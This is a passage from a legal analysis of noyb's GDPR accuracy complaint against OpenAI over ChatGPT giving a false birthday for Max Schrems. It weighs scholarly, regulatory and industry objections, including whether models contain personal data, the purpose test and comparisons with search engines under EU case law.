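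It is less clear whether the new definition would cover what is inside the model. OpenAI could argue that the model's billions of numbers are not personal data in its hands, because it cannot tell which of them relate to Holmen. noyb could reply that OpenAI only has to ask the model about him. If OpenAI won that argument, noyb would lose its main objection to output filters. In a joint opinion on the package issued on 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to drop the new definition.

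The Commission has also proposed a rule for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in an AI system despite precautions. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The rule would not apply to dates of birth, or to criminal convictions, which the GDPR covers in a separate article. But OpenAI could ask why filtering should be enough for someone's medical history and not for Schrems' date of birth. noyb's best reply would be that filtering protects privacy by hiding true facts, whereas Schrems asked OpenAI to correct a false one.

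## Objections from scholars, regulators and industry

Few of noyb's critics dispute that ChatGPT got Schrems' birthday wrong. They disagree with noyb about whether the accuracy principle applies to the error and how much it requires OpenAI to do.

### Does a language model contain personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model contains no personal data. The paper uses the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). Software first splits the text into fragments called tokens, such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and converts them into numbers. After training, the model assigns a high probability to "ller" following "Mü" in certain contexts, which reflects a pattern in German rather than a fact about anyone called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated exam scripts and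 vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person, or to something that belongs to one, but the authority argues that nothing inside a model does this.

If a language model contains no personal data, the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself, as the authority noted in a footnote. Schrems could not then demand that OpenAI change the model, and noyb would lose its objection to output filters. The German industry association Bitkom similarly argues in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that models encode statistical relationships and do not store personal data as databases do.

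Christakis sums up the critics' reply as "If it comes out, it must be in there". The Hamburg authority's answer was that the law counts only means of identification that take proportionate effort, and that extracting training data usually requires expertise, money and access to the original data for comparison. But Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, points out that users can extract training data from a chatbot with a prompt as simple as "Who is ...". She concludes in her submission to Germany's federal regulator, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), that models trained on such data are themselves personal data.

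The argument from fragments would also mean that a printed page contains no personal data, since its letters do not individually refer to anyone either. The authority adds that training, unlike encryption, cannot be fully reversed. Lossy compression of a digital photograph cannot be fully reversed either, yet a compressed photograph of Schrems is still personal data.

The Hamburg data protection commissioner may have abandoned its 2024 position that language models contain no personal data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne heard a case about Meta's plan to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Two people who were present told Pesch, for *AI hot mess*, that the commissioner dropped the position at the hearing. The authority's own account, in HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, mentions no such change. But it describes users' data as having flowed irrevocably into Meta's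 model, which seems inconsistent with the 2024 position.

German courts have not settled whether a language model stores its training data. The Cologne court held that a model is not a "data archive", according to slides by the lawyer Moos (2025). The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that a Munich court, in a copyright case against OpenAI, found song lyrics reproduced inside the model as well as in its answers. Copyright law has its own definition of a reproduction, but the finding makes it harder to argue that a model retains only general patterns from its training.

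The critics are more convincing on the general argument, but it helps Schrems less than it seems to. Extraction shows that a model has memorised something, and the best examples are facts that appear widely online, such as Donald Trump's date of birth. A hallucinated birthday may not be in the model at all, unless ChatGPT gives the same wrong date however one phrases the question.

Schrems' complaint does not depend on this point alone, because it is also about what ChatGPT tells people. The Hamburg paper gives the example of someone who types their name into a chatbot and gets false information back. The authority wrote that this person can demand rectification under Article 16, at least of the chatbot's input and output. De Graaf's broad claim, that a system unable to give accurate results must not generate data about individuals, also concerns output. Hamburg's position would limit the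 remedies available to noyb and make a good filter sufficient, but it would not defeat either claim.

### Statements that read as fiction

A more recent objection concerns whether the output is personal data. In October 2026, the privacy lawyers Jansen, of Volkswagen, and Meyerdierks, of the law firm GSK Stockmann, argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person appears factual or fictional.

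This objection is appealing when the output is obviously fiction. If a user asks for a story in which Schrems travels to Mars, no sensible reader will believe he went, and letting him demand a correction would be absurd.

The Court of Justice defines personal data very broadly. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, it held that "any information" includes opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A story that portrays a real person as a murderer could affect them considerably. It may therefore be simpler to accept that such a story contains personal data and ask whether it is inaccurate, given that its purpose is to entertain.

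Schrems' case does not depend on which approach is right. "He was born on 3 July" reads as a statement of fact, and so did the story about Holmen's conviction. A date of birth is still a factual claim when OpenAI warns that some answers may be wrong, though the company could argue that the warning changes how such sentences read.

### What is ChatGPT for?

The objection from purpose is potentially the most damaging because it could defeat even the narrow claim that OpenAI must correct or delete this one date. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on it in April 2024. The ICO's view has no legal force in the EU, but British law still contains the GDPR's accuracy principle.

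The ICO argued that the purpose of a generative model determines how accurate its output must be. Christakis quotes two of its examples. A model that helps game designers develop storylines may link real people to invented events, whereas a model that summarises customers' complaints must do so accurately. The ICO kept this position largely unchanged in *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, part of the final report it announced in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024).

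*Nowak* supports the ICO on the general principle. The Court held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which they were collected. An exam is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day. His wrong answers help show this, so they are accurate data about him, and he cannot use data protection law to correct them afterwards.

OpenAI could apply the Court's reasoning about exam scripts to Schrems by arguing that it trains a model to predict text, and that the wrong birthday faithfully records what the model predicted. But mistakes in an exam script are useful to the examiner, who wants to find out what the candidate doesn't know, while someone who asks ChatGPT when Schrems was born wants the correct date. The Court also gave an example of real inaccuracy in an exam, where someone mixes up the scripts and attributes one candidate's answers to another. Something similar happened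 when Microsoft's Copilot attributed other people's crimes to Martin Bernklau, a court reporter.

In *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, the Court applied the same test to a Hungarian asylum register. The register listed a transgender man as female, and the authority refused to change the entry because he had not proved he had undergone surgery. The Court reasoned that if the entry served to identify him, it had to reflect the gender he lived in. It left the national court to verify the register's purpose, so the authority's own view of it was not final. By the same logic, OpenAI cannot settle ChatGPT's purpose by telling people in its privacy policy not to rely on the accuracy of its output.

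*Deldits* also helps noyb because the Court held that a state cannot use a gap in its own law, in this case Hungary's lack of a procedure for legally recognising a change of gender, to restrict the right to rectification. noyb could argue that a company likewise cannot rely on a limitation it built into its own product. The comparison is imperfect, because a parliament can fill a gap in the law more easily than an engineer can stop a model from hallucinating, but in both cases the responsible party created the obstacle.

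The evidence about ChatGPT's purpose mostly favours Schrems. OpenAI added web search in 2024 so that people could get current answers with links to sources. Even Barczentewicz, a critic of strict accuracy rules, observes in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism* that users already treat language models like search engines and that developers are responding to this demand.

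During the ICO's consultation, AI developers argued that the businesses and consumers who use a model are chiefly responsible for its accuracy, since they alone define its purpose. This argument doesn't help OpenAI much, because the purpose would then be to inform whenever a user asks for someone's birthday, and to entertain when the same user asks for a story about Mars. A law firm also warned in the consultation that developers would have less reason to spend money on making their models accurate if they could comply merely by publishing disclaimers.

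The purpose test narrows the broad claim. A company could lawfully offer a satire-writing tool that invents things about politicians, even if the tool could not get a fact right. De Graaf's rule needs an exception for such tools, but the exception would not cover ChatGPT when someone asks it a factual question.

### The comparison with search engines

Christakis and Barczentewicz, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argue that the GDPR does not require perfect accuracy. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, funded Christakis' study, although he describes it as independent. He infers from the words "every reasonable step" that a measure may not be reasonable if it is excessively costly or technically unfeasible. Barczentewicz adds that privacy and data protection are not absolute rights, so it would be strange if accuracy were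 an absolute duty. In his view, a false answer breaches the GDPR only if the provider failed to take proportionate steps within its power to reduce the risk.

The objectors' main precedent is *Google Spain* (C-131/12), which the Court of Justice decided in 2014. A Spanish man wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about the auction of his property for unpaid debts. The Court held that Google was a controller, but had to comply only "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google has to consider removing a result for a person's name when that person asks, but does not have to check the whole web in advance.

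A later ruling, *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), strengthens the comparison. EU law forbids processing data about people's health, religion or sex lives, with some exceptions. No search engine could obey this literally, because it would have to examine every page before indexing it. The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engines only when someone requests removal. De Graaf's broad claim depends on reading the words "personal data shall be accurate" literally. The Court declined to read a stricter-sounding rule in a way that would have outlawed search engines, and it could well do the same for chatbots.

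noyb's best reply is that a search engine points to statements that other people have published, whereas a chatbot composes its own. Somebody who finds a false claim through Google can also go after the website. Schrems has nobody to go after but OpenAI, because no website need ever have published the wrong date. OpenAI also trains the model, chooses the filters and decides when the model should decline to answer. If a company's duties depend on its powers and capabilities, OpenAI should have more duties than Google has for its search results.

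This reply justifies holding OpenAI to a stricter standard than a search engine, but not to an impossible one. The comparison with search engines therefore still counts against the broad claim. It does not count against the narrow claim, because Schrems made a request about a specific piece of information, as people are expected to do under *Google Spain*.

Christakis comes close to conceding this. He thinks a chatbot provider could sometimes refuse to remove a public figure's data altogether because of the public interest, but he writes that the provider should then make every reasonable effort to remove any inaccurate information about the person. He expected that filters might one day remove a single false statement without blocking everything else, and current models can do much of this.

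The Court ruled on inaccurate search results in another case against Google (C-460/20) in December 2022. Two managers of an investment group wanted Google to remove links to articles that they said contained false claims. The Court held that they had to show that the information, or at least a more than minor part of it, was manifestly inaccurate. They did not need a court judgment, only evidence they could reasonably be expected to find. Google did not have to investigate, but it had to remove the links if the evidence was good enough.

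Schrems could meet this standard with a copy of his passport. Holmen would need something like an official certificate that he has no criminal record, which is more trouble but still feasible. Vague or disputed claims, such as that a manager misled investors, are much harder to disprove. Since a chatbot's provider produced the statement itself, noyb could fairly argue that the provider should bear more of the burden of proof than Google does.

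The same judgment weakens OpenAI's argument that blocking all information about Schrems would harm the public's right to be informed. The Court held that freedom of expression cannot prevail where a significant part of the information is false. OpenAI might reply that a birthday is a minor detail in a long biography, but if somebody asks only for the date, a wrong date makes the whole answer false.

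### The costs of a strict rule

Google argued in a June 2024 policy paper, which Christakis quotes, that privacy controls should focus on the application rather than the model. It reasoned that leaks and false statements about private people often happen when someone uses the product, and that this stage offers more opportunity for safeguards. A chatbot could, for instance, detect a name in a question, check whether it belongs to a public figure, and decline to answer if it doesn't.

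That would have protected Holmen, but probably not Schrems, who is well known. It would also make chatbots less useful if developers applied it too widely. Christakis gives the example of a user who wants help with a CV, which a chatbot can hardly provide if it refuses to mention any identifiable person. He also warns of the environmental impact of constant retraining.

A large AI developer told the ICO that it would be impossible to verify every personal fact in its training data, and that using only accurate data would make models worse by making the data less diverse. The ICO accepted that verification has limits, but it still expects developers to understand how accurate their data are and to be open about it.

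Strict correction might harm other people's privacy. Pesch thinks that models are personal data and that false answers about people violate the accuracy principle. She also rejects developers' claims that removing data from a model is impossible, calling it merely laborious. But she cites research suggesting that removing one person's data can make the remaining data easier to extract, so she concedes that a filter may sometimes protect people adequately.

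Barczentewicz worries more about losing future benefits. He compares language models to search engines in the late 1990s, when strict rules might have stunted a technology that people now take for granted. The comparison has some force against a ban but less against a duty to fix known errors, since search engines have had to handle removal requests since 2014 and remain useful.

Some scholars describe an "accuracy paradox" in which people check chatbots less as the chatbots become more accurate, so the remaining errors may do more damage. Magnussen and Böhme cite research showing that many users already believe generated text because it is fluent and has no obvious inconsistencies. A regulator who looks only at accuracy may also miss statements that are true but misleading. For example, a chatbot could truthfully write that Bernklau's name appears in many articles about child abuse, but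 this would badly mislead readers unless it added that he was the reporter.

The paradox is a good reason not to judge a chatbot's safety by its error rate alone, but it does not justify OpenAI leaving Schrems' birthday wrong. If anything, people are more likely to believe a false answer from a generally reliable chatbot, which gives the person described a greater need for a correction.

### Which objections succeed

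The comparison with search engines refutes the broad claim, at least in its strict form. The Court of Justice has adapted data protection duties to what a company can do, and the drawbacks of a strict rule are a reason for it to do so again. A developer that takes every reasonable step should be allowed to offer a chatbot that sometimes makes false statements about people.

None of the objections defeats the narrow claim. The argument from purpose would defeat it if OpenAI could show that ChatGPT is not meant to inform people, but that is implausible given how people use ChatGPT and that OpenAI added web search to it. Hamburg's view of models and the distinction between fact and fiction defeat neither claim.

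OpenAI's best remaining defence is that it may not have neglected a reasonable step in February 2024 if it had no practical way to correct the birthday then. That would be an argument against a fine, but not against an order to correct the date now.
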